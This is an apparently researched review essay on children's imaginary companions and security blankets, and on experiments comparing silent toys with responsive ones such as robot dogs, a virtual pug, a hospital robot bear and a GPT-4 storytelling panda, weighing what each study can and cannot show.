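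In *Social provisions of real and imaginary relationships in early childhood*, Gleason (2002) asked 60 four-year-olds how much conflict, care, practical help and power their relationships involved, and they gave different answers for different people. Davis and colleagues describe later work by Gleason and Hohmann that compared imaginary companions with real children. The imaginary companions resembled friends who returned the child's friendship, while children were less keen to play with or confide in a real child who did not return it.

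How children relate to an imaginary companion may matter more than what type of companion it is. *Imaginary Companions and Young Children's Coping and Competence* reports on 72 children aged three to six and their mothers. Neither having a companion nor its type made any difference to how the children coped with problems, but those who treated the companion as an equal chose more constructive ways of coping and received higher social ratings from their teachers. Gleason, who is cautious about such findings, told Science Friday that children with egalitarian imaginary friendships are very slightly ahead in understanding friendship, but that she does not know whether they gain that understanding from the companion or had it beforehand.

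An AI toy does not fit neatly into either category. It has a body, like the personified objects that children usually feed and put to bed, but it can talk like a playmate or a teacher. The two children who owned Gremmy treated it both ways. Findings about silent toys may therefore not apply to talking ones, even if they look identical.

### How children with companions differ

The clearest difference between children with and without imaginary companions is in how they talk about other people. Davis and colleagues asked their five-year-olds to describe a best friend, then classified remarks such as "He's kind when I hurt myself" as being about the friend's mind and remarks such as "She rides a bicycle" as being about behaviour. Children with imaginary companions made 30% of their remarks about the mind, compared with 13% for the other children. The difference remained after adjustment for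 vocabulary, sex and social class.

The same children took six tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. In one, a child who has seen that a container holds something unexpected must predict what another child, who has not looked inside, will think is in it. Here the two groups scored about the same.

An earlier paper, *Individual differences in children's private speech* (Davis, Meins and Fernyhough, 2013), examined *private speech*, the talk children direct at themselves while they act. Many psychologists think it helps children direct their own behaviour. Vygotsky held that it begins in conversation with other people and gradually turns into silent thought, so researchers treat muttering and whispering as more advanced than talking aloud. The team filmed 148 five-year-olds playing for about five minutes while their mothers filled in forms. The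 table gives results from both papers.

| Measure at age five | With a companion | Without | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks about a best friend that concern the mind | 29.6% | 12.6% | Yes |
| Theory-of-mind tests passed, out of 6 | 4.2 | 4.0 | No |
| Helpful and considerate behaviour, out of 10 | 8.3 | 7.9 | No |
| Vocabulary score | 103.1 | 103.6 | No |
| Muttered or whispered remarks to self | 3.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
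| Audible remarks to self about the play | 4.9 | 4.3 | No |

The differences are smaller in practice than the percentages suggest. Children made only about five remarks each about their best friend, so those with companions made about one more remark about the friend's mind. The whispering result depends partly on a few very talkative children. When the researchers removed six extreme scores, five of them from children with companions, the averages fell to 1.9 and 0.8, although the difference remained reliable. Children with companions at first spoke for toys and engaged in other fantasy talk slightly more than the other children, but slightly less once three extreme scores were removed.

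The two papers almost certainly describe the same children, so they should not count as independent evidence. Both report 68 children with companions, of which 47 were invisible and 34 were confirmed by mothers, and both give the same average duration to two decimal places.

Other teams have found that children with imaginary companions have advantages in communication. In an experiment by Roby and Kidd, which Davis and colleagues summarise, children looked at four pictures of the same clown, each with a red or green collar and a top hat or bobble hat. They had to describe one picture so that an adult behind a screen could pick it out. Children with companions were better at naming the detail that mattered and leaving out the rest. When the adult described a picture for the children to pick out, the two groups did equally well. Trionfi and Reese found that children with companions told richer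 stories, both from fiction and from their own lives, although their language skills were no better than other children's.

In these experiments, as in the best-friend study, the advantage appears in what children choose to say. Davis and colleagues similarly distinguish having an ability from using it unprompted. Perhaps children with imaginary friends know no more about minds than their classmates do, but think about minds more often. That would explain why some earlier studies found an advantage in theory of mind and others did not, but so would the different tests those studies used.

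Only a few studies have followed children over time. The largest discussed here is *The characteristics and correlates of fantasy in school-age children* (2004), in which the psychologists Marjorie Taylor and Stephanie Carlson and their colleagues tested 152 preschoolers and retested 100 of them three years later. Preschoolers who had an imaginary companion or regularly pretended to be someone else did better on theory of mind tests. Theory of mind at age four predicted how well the children understood emotions three years later.

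The follow-up also found that school-age children who did not pretend to be other people or animals scored lower on understanding emotions. This result is shaky because, according to a University of Washington press release, 95% of the school-age children did pretend in this way, which leaves only about five who did not. The result also concerns children acting as characters themselves, so it does not show that having an imaginary companion helps.

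The biggest differences appear in parents' reports on autistic children. Davis, Slater and colleagues (2022), in *Autistic children who create imaginary companions*, surveyed 124 parents of children aged 5 to 12, and about half said their child had a companion. The children with companions averaged 66 on a theory-of-mind questionnaire scored from 21 to 84, compared with 56 for those without. On a social-skills scale from 35 to 140, they averaged 88, compared with 72. They were also more interested in making friends, but had no more close friends than the others.

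However, one parent supplied all the answers about each child. Parents who watch closely may be more likely to know about an imaginary friend and to notice signs of social understanding, so their reports could show a difference even if the children were alike. Judging from the published statistics, fewer than 50 of the 124 children were included in the adjusted comparisons. The study is good evidence that many autistic children invent companions, but much weaker evidence that they benefit from doing so.

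### Which comes first?

Having an imaginary companion is sometimes associated with better social understanding, for three possible reasons. Children who are already good at thinking about minds may be more inclined to invent a companion. Inventing a companion may improve that skill. A third factor, such as the way parents talk, may encourage both.

A study of babies gives some support to the skills-first explanation. *Goal Attribution toward Non-Human Objects during Infancy Predicts Imaginary Companion Status* followed a Japanese sample of children who were first tested between 4 and 10.5 months old. The babies watched videos of a human hand or a mechanical claw reaching for one of two toys, while an eye tracker recorded how early they looked at the target. Looking at the toy before the claw reached it suggests that a baby thinks the claw has a goal. Babies who anticipated the claw sooner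 were more likely to have imaginary companions at age four, even after adjustment for their age at the first test. How early they anticipated the human hand did not predict whether they had companions. The link with the claw is somewhat plausible, because inventing a friend out of a toy panda also involves attributing goals to an object. But the sample had 19 children, only 4 of whom had no companion, so the result needs repeating.

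Those who think the companion comes first usually explain this by simulation. To decide what a toy rabbit wants for lunch, a child has to imagine wanting something and then attribute the wish to the rabbit. She does much the same when she works out what her brother wants, so practice with the rabbit should help her understand him. The infant study cites work by Lillard and Kavanaugh in which children who had companions at three later did better on false-belief tests. This order fits the companion-first view, but companions were not the main focus of that research, and a third factor could produce the same order.

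Davis and colleagues also use timing to argue that companions may help private speech develop. Most of the companions that mothers knew about had existed for a long time, so many of them probably appeared before private speech reached its peak. But if talking to a companion develops private speech, children who have had one for longer should be further ahead, and the researchers found no such relationship. The test was weak because it could include only the 34 children whose mothers knew about the companion. The researchers also suggest that the age at which a child has the companion may matter more than how long it lasts. They take seriously the reverse explanation, that a child who is developing inner conversation might turn one of the voices into a friend.

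Family differences could be a third factor. In the best-friend study, children with companions came from slightly better-off homes, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. *Prevalence of imaginary companions among Chinese children aged 4 to 6 years* found more play with companions in the highest income group than in the lowest. Adjusting for social class accounts for some of these family differences, but not for how parents talk. Japanese researchers found that parents who talked more to their babies about thoughts and feelings were more likely to have children who later had companions. Such talk could easily also teach children about minds, whether or not they have an imaginary friend.

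These explanations can all be partly right. A child who is good at thinking about minds may invent a companion, improve that skill a little by playing with it, and have parents who encourage the play.

### Teaching children to invent a companion

An experiment could separate the explanations by giving imaginary companions to some children, chosen at random, and not to others. Researchers did not know whether this was possible until Davis, King and colleagues (2022), in *When my mummy and daddy aren't looking at me*, tried teaching nine children at a primary school in Yorkshire to create imaginary companions. The children were aged four to six and, according to their parents, had never had one.

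The children met a researcher in the school library. At the first session each invented a friend and gave it some characteristics. Four weeks later they introduced their friends to the group and drew them, and at week 8 they talked to their friends on a plastic mobile phone. At week 12 they played together with a box of invisible toys. The researcher then interviewed each child alone, and again at weeks 24 and 36.

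All nine children described a companion at week 12. By week 36 one girl had moved away, and seven of the remaining eight still had theirs. The companions had developed too. Zoe, a mole with rainbow skin, began with 44 babies, who were toddlers by the next interview and five by the one after. Rosie, a horse with an ice-cream cone on her head, helped her inventor with maths when the girl's parents were not looking, and was the fourth player in games of Ludo. A companion called Chloe would not do as she was told and woke her inventor at half past two in the morning.

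The researchers compared these interviews with interviews of nine children from County Durham who had invented companions unprompted. The two sets of companions had similar personalities and served similar purposes. The main difference was that six of the nine taught companions were animals or fantasy creatures, whereas seven of the nine spontaneous ones were human in form. This is probably because the researcher offered a choice between an animal and a human in the first session, and the children heard what the others had picked.

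Nobody asked the parents whether the children played with these friends at home. The same woman ran the sessions and asked the questions, so some children may have told her what she wanted to hear, although their stories stayed consistent over six months, which makes politeness alone a less likely explanation. More importantly, the study had no control group and reports no change in social skills. It shows that the experiment may be feasible, but not whether the companions help the children.

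It also shows that adults can prompt a child to invent a companion without taking over the invention. The researcher suggested having a friend, but the mole and her 44 babies were the child's idea.

### Does pretending help children develop?

Researchers have argued for decades about whether pretend play, with or without an imaginary companion, helps children develop. In their 2013 review, *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development*, Angeline Lillard and colleagues considered whether pretending is crucial, is one of several routes to the same skills, or merely accompanies the real cause, such as an attentive adult.

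They found that sound studies gave conflicting results on whether pretend play was correlated with theory of mind. Some training experiments had reported benefits, but these did not recur when the testers did not know which children had been trained. For language, storytelling and control of emotions, the evidence was too thin to decide between the three positions. They concluded that the evidence did not support strong claims for the unique importance of pretend play.

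Later trials have been somewhat more encouraging, for a narrow range of skills. Goldstein and Lerner (2018), in *Dramatic pretend play games uniquely improve emotional control in young children*, randomly assigned 97 four-year-olds from low-income families to pretend games or other activities. Acting out animals, people and feelings improved the children's control of their own emotions, but none of the other social and emotional skills measured. Davis and colleagues describe a five-week programme in which adults used prompts and demonstrations to encourage imaginative play in autistic children. Children who took part became better at describing their own emotions when talking about past events, and a control group did not.

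Adults led the pretending in both trials, so neither tests what a child gains from a friend she has invented and plays with alone. Still, their results make it less likely that pretend play is only a by-product of other advantages.

### What an AI companion could displace

The argument that AI companions will deprive children of a developmental benefit assumes that inventing a companion helps children, and that it helps because they make up both sides of the conversation. It also assumes that a talking toy would replace this invention rather than television or some other pastime. The evidence for a benefit is mixed, and no study described here separates the effect of making up the other side from the effect of having someone to talk to.

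On some theories, a toy that replies might even help a child's development. *The psychological significance of play with imaginary companions in early childhood* points out that imaginary friends do not provide the immediate feedback that real playmates do. A talking toy does, though the quality of its feedback is uncertain. If Vygotsky was right that private speech grows out of conversation, talking to such a toy could also contribute to private speech. The philosophical paper *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, which discusses robot friends alongside imaginary ones, also considers it debatable whether imaginary companions improve children's skills or result from them.

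The best evidence in these studies on whether devices replace imaginary friends is an anecdote in which an imaginary friend replaced some device use. A nine-year-old girl in Mashhad said that she watched less television and used her tablet less because of her imaginary friend. Her mother, who didn't know about the friend, had remarked on the change. The reverse might also happen, with an entertaining AI toy drawing a child away from an imaginary friend, but one girl's account cannot show how often either happens.

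Even if the whole argument held, the measured loss would probably be modest. Five-year-olds without imaginary companions did as well on theory of mind as those with them, and their mothers and teachers reported no more behaviour problems than those of the other children. Marjorie Taylor, quoted in Science Friday's *The Truth About Imaginary Friends*, writes that the absence of an imaginary friend reveals nothing about a child's intellectual abilities. Parents have little reason to fear that a child who never invents one will fall behind.

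Children invent friends for fun, for company and to help them through things like swimming lessons, not in order to develop. Those benefits matter even if they don't improve test scores. If a boy stops wondering where his imaginary friend Bing is because a toy bear is always available to play with, he has lost something he enjoyed.

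## Experiments comparing silent toys with ones that respond

Experiments can come closer than interviews can to establishing what a companion does for a child, because children interviewed about their companions chose to have them. In an experiment, researchers can give similar children different companions or give every child each companion in turn. Psychologists have done this since the 1970s, first with blankets and later with robot dogs, virtual dogs and a robot bear. These machines are now outdated. The dogs could not hold a conversation, and an adult in the corridor supplied the bear's voice. But comparing them with silent toys still isolates part of what changes when a toy responds.

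### Blankets in an unfamiliar room

In 1975, the psychologists Passman and Weisberg left young children in an unfamiliar playroom with their mother, their blanket, a favourite hard toy, or none of these. Children with their mother or a blanket played and explored more, and cried less, than the rest. According to Richard Passman's encyclopedia article *Security Objects*, the blanket comforted children as well as the mother did, but only if they were attached to it. Children who had a blanket but were not attached to it adapted relatively badly.

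The hard toy is the most useful comparison because the children knew and liked it, yet it helped them less than the blanket did. A child can be fond of a toy that doesn't help her much when she is frightened, and the same could be true of an AI toy, particularly one with a plastic body.

A later experiment used a doctor's examination instead of a strange room. Ybarra, Passman and Eisenberg (2000), in *The Presence of Security Blankets or Mothers (or Both) Affects Distress*, randomly assigned children to be examined with their mother, their blanket, both or neither. Passman reports that attached children who had their blanket seemed less distressed than children without one. Their heart rate and blood pressure also indicated less stress, so the evidence did not depend only on observers' impressions.

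The blanket does all this without responding. Passman writes that an attached child can be comforted just by seeing it. Recordings of the mother's voice can also help children settle, which suggests that a comforting object could make sound, although in those recordings the child already loves the person speaking.

In a particularly frightening situation, a blanket can be less effective than the mother. *Preferences for Mothers and Security Blankets and Their Effectiveness as Reinforcers* (Passman and Adams, 1982), a study of 100 preschool children, also found that the children chose their mothers more often than their blankets. This favours Zak Stein over Winnicott on whether the mother or the object matters more, though Winnicott was writing about infants. Needing a blanket doesn't point to a poor relationship with the mother, either. *Relations between children's attachments to their mothers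 and to security blankets* (2004), a study of 67 toddlers, found no link between attachment to a blanket and secure attachment to the mother.

Most of this evidence concerns the younger children for whom AI toys are sold. Passman describes a survey of the mothers of almost 700 American children, in which 60% of children were at least mildly attached to a blanket at 18 months, 57% at 39 months, 40% at four years and 16% at five and a quarter. A three-year-old who is given a talking toy may well already be attached to a blanket, but a six-year-old usually won't be.

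### The copying machine

Children who are attached to an object care about having that particular one, even when a replacement looks identical. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, showed children aged three to six a machine that appeared to copy anything put inside it. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and a hidden accomplice supplied the replicas. The children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an object they were attached to than for a favourite toy.

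University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* reports that a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the object they took to bed, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. These proportions come from small numbers. The 2017 Women's Health Today blog post *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment* reports that four children refused the copying and 13 out of 18 turned down the duplicate.

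In a second study, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an exact copy, but they did not value the original over the copy for another kind of valuable object. Hood and Bloom conclude that children become attached to individual things for reasons unrelated to how they look or feel.

An AI toy's identity is harder to define. If the bear breaks, its maker could send an identical one loaded with the old bear's notes about the child, so that it greets her by name and asks about the dentist. The copying experiment suggests that an attached child might still reject the replacement. A software update keeps the old body but changes how the character talks. Hood and Bloom's toys had no character apart from the one the child gave them, so their results don't show whether she would feel that the updated bear was still her bear.

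### A robot dog and a stuffed dog

The best evidence directly comparing a silent toy with a responsive one is about 25 years old. In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2004) gave 80 children aged about three to six a 45-minute session with both AIBO, a Sony robot dog that could stand, walk up to a child and look for a ball, and a plush dog of about the same size. Half the children met AIBO first and half the plush dog. They played with each dog for two or three minutes, then kept playing while a researcher asked them questions. The team filmed the sessions and counted what the children did.

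| What the children did | Times with the robot dog | Times with the stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get a response from it | 683 | 180 |
| Made it move, make sounds or act | 20 | 207 |
| Petted, hugged or greeted it | 294 | 310 |
| Handled it roughly or threw it | 39 | 184 |
| Startled or moved away from it | 143 | 1 |
| Inspected or explored it | 221 | 150 |

Every difference except the one in affection was statistically reliable. (The categories add up to slightly more than the totals that the paper gives, but the discrepancy is tiny beside most of the differences.)

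Two of the researchers' examples illustrate the numbers. One child threw a toy for the stuffed dog and called "Go get it!" When nothing happened, the child picked the dog up and hopped it across to the toy. Another child saw AIBO looking for a ball, put the ball in front of it and said "Kick it!" Both children gave the dog an order, but only the first had to act out the dog's response.

Children animated the stuffed dog ten times as often as the robot, AIBO. This is the closest these experiments come to direct evidence that a responsive toy takes over part of the child's role. Batya Friedman, one of the researchers, made a similar contrast in the University of Washington's *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002), saying that children tend to have a rich fantasy life with stuffed animals, while AIBO gives cues that prompt "a real social rapport".

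The study shows that children do less of the acting when a toy can act by itself, but not that they imagine less. A dog that walks doesn't need a child to hop it across the floor, and the count covers only visible acts. A child who told AIBO to kick the ball could have been imagining a whole football match. The children also tried to get a response from the stuffed dog 180 times, so they did not simply treat it as a puppet. They said much the same things about the two dogs, even though they treated them very differently.

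The difference in rough handling has at least two explanations. Children may have been gentler with AIBO because they thought of it as something like a living dog, the explanation the researchers lean toward. They may also have been a little afraid of it, since they startled or moved away from it 143 times. Kahn and colleagues call the rough handling "mistreatment", but Winnicott would have seen some value in children discovering that a toy survives it, and these children discovered this much less often with the robot.

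Kahn and colleagues suspect that relationships with robot pets will be morally impoverished, because children would be practising care on something that isn't alive and responds in fewer ways than an animal does. Their experiment did not include a living dog for comparison, but The Psychologist describes a later study by Melson, Kahn and colleagues that did. Nearly half of the children petted the robot gently at least once, and the children were no more likely to say that hitting the robot was acceptable than that hitting the real dog was. Older children tended to see the robot as less real.

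### A virtual dog and a stuffed dog

Few children ever owned an AIBO, which cost about $2,000, but many more have had a pet on a screen. In *Biological, Psychological, and Social Properties Children and Adults Attribute to Virtual Agents*, Aguiar (2016) reports two studies, done with Marjorie Taylor, that compared a stuffed pug with a virtual pug from the video game Nintendogs. The virtual pug moved almost constantly, looked tired or dirty when it needed care, and licked the screen to invite petting.

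Young children often fall into a pattern when answering many yes-or-no questions in a row, so Aguiar and Taylor used a guessing game. Each child first petted, fed and brushed both dogs. The child then watched a video of a boy or girl who owned both, and guessed which dog each of the owner's remarks was about. In the first study, 16 children aged four to six could also answer that it might be either dog, and often did. They clearly favoured one dog for only two remarks, about hugging it and sleeping with it, and both times they picked the stuffed one. In the second study, 33 children aged about five and six had to pick one dog.

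| Remark in the video | Chose the stuffed dog | Chose the virtual dog | Reliable preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging him makes me feel safe | 27 | 6 | Stuffed |
| He protects me | 25 | 8 | Stuffed |
| I love him | 24 | 9 | Stuffed |
| I tell him my secrets | 18 | 13 | No |
| He's a really good friend | 15 | 17 | No |
| He needs me to take care of him | 14 | 19 | No |
| He makes me laugh | 8 | 24 | Virtual |
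| He always wants to play, even when I'm busy | 7 | 26 | Virtual |

Broadly, the children expected comfort and love from the stuffed dog and entertainment from the virtual one. But they showed no reliable preference for either dog on 16 of the 25 remarks, including several about friendship and about the dog acting for itself. Thirteen children thought "He can sometimes surprise me" referred to the stuffed dog, which couldn't move on its own. Aguiar and Taylor point out that the experimenter had animated the stuffed dog while introducing it, which may have contributed to this response.

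Given the choice, 25 of the 33 children asked to play with the virtual dog, even though most of the same children connected love with the other toy. Comparing the toys only by which one a child reaches for first would miss this difference.

Touch may be only part of the explanation. Children can't cuddle a dog on a screen, a disadvantage that a plush AI toy would not have. But Aguiar found something similar with human characters in a later study, in which 30 children aged five to eight looked at pictures of a virtual child, a doll, a real child and a child on a video call. They rated the doll above the virtual child for love, companionship and sharing secrets, and even for the chance of a two-way relationship.

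Aguiar suggests two reasons why programming may get in the way of friendship. A scripted character soon runs out of things to do, so the relationship cannot develop. The child also has little control over it, whereas a doll can become whatever the child wants. Her dissertation does not separate these reasons, but they lead to opposite predictions about AI toys. A toy with a language model should reduce children's preference for the doll if that preference comes from the limits of scripts, but might strengthen it if children prefer being in charge, because the toy makes up its own lines.

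Responsive pets may also teach children about care. Aguiar cites a study by Tsai and Kaufman in which school-age children without pets fed, washed and walked a Nintendogs puppy for three weeks. Afterwards, their scores for empathy and humane attitudes towards animals had risen. As Aguiar describes it, the study compared the children only with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement might have come from taking the same test twice.

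### Comfort after a war and in hospital

A silent toy can also help when researchers supply it. Aguiar and Taylor describe two experiments by Sadeh and colleagues after the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon. The researchers gave children aged three to six a stuffed dog to look after. Two months later, these children's parents reported fewer stress symptoms than parents in a comparison group. The parents knew whether their child had the toy, which could have influenced their answers. Still, two months is a long follow-up for research in this area.

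*Social Robots for Hospitalized Children* (Logan et al., 2019) describes a trial that randomly assigned 54 hospital patients aged 3 to 10 to a responsive robot teddy bear called Huggable, an animated version of the bear on a tablet, or an ordinary plush bear with a person present. Children who had the robot reported more positive feelings than those who had the plush bear, and they sounded more joyful and agreeable than children in either other group. MIT News' *Study* (2019) adds that the children with the robot got out of bed and moved about more, asked it personal questions, and invited it to come back and meet their families. Their parents also thought they were in less pain.

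But a human specialist operated Huggable, so it was not an AI companion. The specialist sat in the hall, watched through cameras and spoke through the bear, using software that raised the pitch of their voice to sound childlike. They sang nursery rhymes with the younger patients and played I Spy with the older ones. *Huggable* (2018), an earlier paper on the trial, calls this a Wizard-of-Oz study, the usual name for research in which a hidden person operates a machine that seems to work by itself. The tablet bear worked the same way. All three groups therefore had some human company, and the trial mainly compared ways of providing it.

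Emond, an outside commentator quoted in Lisa Rapaport's news report, noted that some outcomes improved in every group, including the one with the plush bear, and that the trial could not show whether the robot would do better than a visit from a person. This seems right. The result is encouraging for a specialist who wants to reach a shy child through a robotic bear. It is little help in predicting what the bear would do without an operator in the hall, who could hear that a child was frightened and change the game.

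### Characters that wait for an answer

The strongest evidence in favour of responsive characters comes from teaching. Digital Wellness Lab's *Children & Artificial Intelligence*, a review that does not cover ChatGPT and similar systems, describes three studies by Calvert and colleagues (2020) of a maths game. Children aged four to six learned to add one to a number with the cartoon character Dora the Explorer. A hidden researcher controlled Dora's replies. The children talked more about maths when her replies fitted what they had said than when her replies did not. Children who felt closer to Dora also did better.

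However, the children solved the problems just as quickly when Dora was absent and a voice responded to them instead. A relevant reply therefore seems to matter more for learning sums than having a character give it. The researchers tested the children immediately after the game, so nobody knows how long they remembered what they learned.

Ying Xu and colleagues tested a similar idea with Elinor, a character from a science programme on the American broadcaster PBS. They built episodes in which Elinor asked questions, listened and gave feedback. Children answered 93% of her questions, and 88% of those answers were on topic. These children did better on a science test than children who watched without any interaction. They also scored higher than children who saw a version of Elinor that only seemed to interact, but that difference was much less certain and just missed the usual threshold for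 statistical significance. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from being asked a question and given time to think.

Reading robots have produced mixed results. Moffat, Cahill and colleagues (2025), in *Children with and without reading difficulty value robot reading companions*, summarise several earlier trials:

- Hsiao and colleagues had two- and three-year-olds play a literacy game twice a week for two months, either with a robot or on a tablet. The robot group improved more on most measures.
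- Hyun and colleagues found that four- and five-year-olds learned to recognise more words with a robot than with a laptop.
- Michaelis and Mutlu sent robots home with children aged 10 to 12 for 13 days and compared them with a paper reading log. Both groups were about equally engaged in reading, but those with the robot were more motivated at the end and believed that they understood more.

The tablet and the laptop also ran interactive games, so the first two trials compare one responsive machine with another. They test the effect of having a robot physically present. Moffat and colleagues also warn that results from one robot may not apply to another, and that larger studies need to replicate them.

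A responsive toy can influence children's opinions as well as teach them. Digital Wellness Lab describes an experiment by Williams and colleagues (2018) in which a talking doll changed children's answers to moral questions, such as whether it was all right to tease another child, but could not get them to break a rule against opening a box. The review also cites evidence that children may behave differently around a robot to protect their reputation. If they do the same around an AI bear, the bear is not the undemanding presence Winnicott had in mind.

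### From scripts and operators to language models

The characters in these trials didn't use language models, but followed a script, chose among prepared responses or were controlled by a person. Someone had therefore decided what each character was meant to teach and knew roughly what it would say.

There is less controlled evidence on language models, especially for the youngest children. In their September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, Çeri and Yılmaz found little research on children under five. They base their case that AI can help these children learn on studies in secondary schools and universities, and acknowledge that this is an argument by analogy. In October 2026, Xiao and colleagues also said that research on how children interact with generative AI toys was limited. Their two-week project with 76 children had no comparison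 group.

Çeri and Yılmaz argue that AI is more likely to support development when a session has a time limit and a goal, an adult helps direct it, and the system behaves predictably. Dora's maths game met most of these conditions. A talking bear in a child's bedroom usually meets none of them, because it provides company at any hour with no adult in the conversation. Good results from the maths game are therefore weak evidence that the bear supports development, even if the bear is far better at talking.

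### Short sessions with somebody else's toy

Most of the direct comparisons lasted an hour or less. Kahn and colleagues gave children 45 minutes for both dogs, including the interview, and free play in Aguiar and Taylor's studies lasted three minutes. Only one of the 33 children in the second of those studies had ever played Nintendogs, so it is unsurprising that most wanted to try it. Kevin Hommel, a specialist in behavioural medicine who commented on the hospital trial for MIT News, asked whether children would keep using such robots or whether the robots would "lose their luster" after a while. Researchers cannot find that out in an hour-long session. If interest fades quickly, these experiments overestimate both the benefits and the potential harm of a responsive toy.

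The toys also belonged to the experimenters, so the children had little time to grow attached to them. In the blanket experiments, an object comforted only the children who were attached to it, and in the copying machine study, attached children would not accept a substitute. Gjersoe, Hall and Hood found in *Children attribute mental lives to toys only when they are emotionally attached* that attachment also affects whether children think of a toy as having a mind. The comparisons may therefore underestimate what a child's own silent toy does for her. They may also underestimate AI toys, since a child who has talked to the same bear for a year has had time to grow attached to it.

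None of the experiments described here followed children's imaginary play for months. Hsiao and colleagues measured literacy over two months with a robot, and Sadeh and colleagues measured stress over two months with a stuffed dog. It remains unknown whether the children who let AIBO walk by itself would have started making up adventures for it once they were used to it, or whether they did so with their own toys at home.

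## Experiments on what children think a talking machine is

A child with an imaginary friend knows who is speaking, because she makes up the friend's lines herself. Hardly any of the children in Taylor and Mottweiler's interviews seemed confused about this. When an AI bear talks, a child hears words she did not make up and has to work out whether anyone is really speaking to her. Her conclusion could affect whether she takes the bear's advice or feels guilty about switching it off.

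### Pretending, believing and acting as if

When a five-year-old tucks a blanket round an AI bear and says that it is cold, her behaviour alone doesn't show whether she believes it. She may be pretending, in which case she knows that the bear can't feel cold and would say so if an adult asked her seriously. She may believe it, in which case she would tell the adult that the bear is cold. Or she may be acting as if the bear were cold without having thought about whether it is, much as adults scold a computer that restarts at the wrong moment.

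*Imagining Others' Minds* draws this distinction in discussing *anthropomorphism*, the habit of crediting animals and things with human-like minds. It calls sincere belief "strong" anthropomorphism and unthinking behaviour "weak" anthropomorphism. Neither an adult scolding a computer nor a child at play would seriously defend what their behaviour implies, but the child knows she is pretending, while the adult usually hasn't noticed the implication.

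These three cases probably call for different responses. A child who is pretending needs no correction. Information may help a child who holds a false belief. But a child who acts as if the bear had feelings may already know the facts and still find it hard to say no to the bear.

Researchers mostly ask children directly what a machine can think or feel. This helps to separate what children believe from how they behave, but it is less good at separating belief from pretence, since a child may treat the question as part of the game. Severson and Carlson (2010) raised this problem for robots, asking whether people believe what they imagine about a robot's experiences or are pretending.

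### The robot in the closet

One of the most detailed experiments predates today's chatbots by a decade. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to a humanoid robot called Robovie. For 15 minutes it talked to each child about coral, asked for a hug and played I Spy. Then a researcher interrupted and told Robovie to go into the closet. The robot said that this was unfair, that the researcher had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark. The researcher put it in anyway, and another researcher then interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

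| Child's answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 53% | 27% | 20% |

Each age group had 30 children. The 9- and 12-year-olds gave similar answers, apart from the vote, but the 15-year-olds were more sceptical. The oldest group scored about half a standard deviation below the younger two on questions about Robovie's mind and social life, and 0.8 below on questions about its *moral standing*, meaning whether its treatment matters for the robot's own sake. These differences were calculated from the published averages. Psychologists write a difference in standard deviations as *d*, and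 conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The children placed Robovie somewhere between a person and a thing. While 98% said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, 54% said it was wrong to put Robovie there, and none said so of a broom. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test of moral reasoning, in which a child had to judge the act wrong, even in a country where people did it all the time, and give a reason about fairness or welfare. The share of children who met this standard was 31% for Robovie and 74% for a person. When asked whether Robovie was alive, 38% would not say either yes or no, and one called it "half living, half not".

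Almost all the children hugged Robovie when it asked. Since 40% of the whole group would not say that it had feelings, some of those who hugged it were presumably acting as if it did. When Robovie complimented the children on their shoes but wrongly called them orange, 58% did not correct it, and over a third of these said later that they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward.

The researchers were remotely controlling Robovie, including what it said. Near the end of each interview, they mentioned another child who thought that a person at a nearby computer was controlling the robot, and 81% of the children said that this child was wrong. Their mistake was the opposite of that made by a child who thinks there is somebody inside an AI bear, because they denied that a person was involved when one was.

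The study does not show how much the protests mattered, because every child heard them. A robot that went into the closet quietly would have made a useful comparison. Without it, the results can't separate what children think of robots from what they think when a robot tells them it is frightened.

### Smart speakers and a storytelling panda

Children also think more ordinary machines have some kind of mind. For *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and a small humanoid robot called Nao. According to Cosmos' *Be careful around the home*, the children generally thought Alexa was more intelligent than the Roomba, and believed people should not yell at or harm either.

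A child may object to yelling at a machine without thinking it can suffer. The Duke Institute for Brain Sciences quotes one 10-year-old who worried about breaking the microphone and another who said that "the robot will actually feel really sad". Both answers would count as objections to yelling, but only the second implies that the machine has moral standing. The Robovie finding that 79% thought it would be wrong for visiting aliens to crush the robot and recycle it is also ambiguous, because some of them may only have disliked the waste.

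*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on young children and a language model. In the study, 23 children aged 5 and 6 made up stories with a parent and with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4, in either order, and then with both together. Only two of the children had used a chatbot before. Afterwards the researchers asked the children whether Fluffo and the parent could do various things, and scored each kind of ability from 0 to 5.

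The children gave Fluffo average scores of 4.4 for knowing and learning, 4.0 for seeing and hearing, 3.7 for imagining and 3.6 for feeling, and gave their parents between 4.6 and 5.0 on all four. They distinguished the panda from their parents least on knowing (*d* = 0.54) and most on feeling (*d* = 0.81). Their answers also varied widely, with scores for Fluffo's feelings ranging from 0 to 5.

These scores are high for a machine. In *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, which used the same set of abilities, children gave humanoid robots an average of 2.7 and a human 4.6. Making up stories with a machine, even for 20 minutes or less, may make it seem to have more of a mind. But the two groups of children were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

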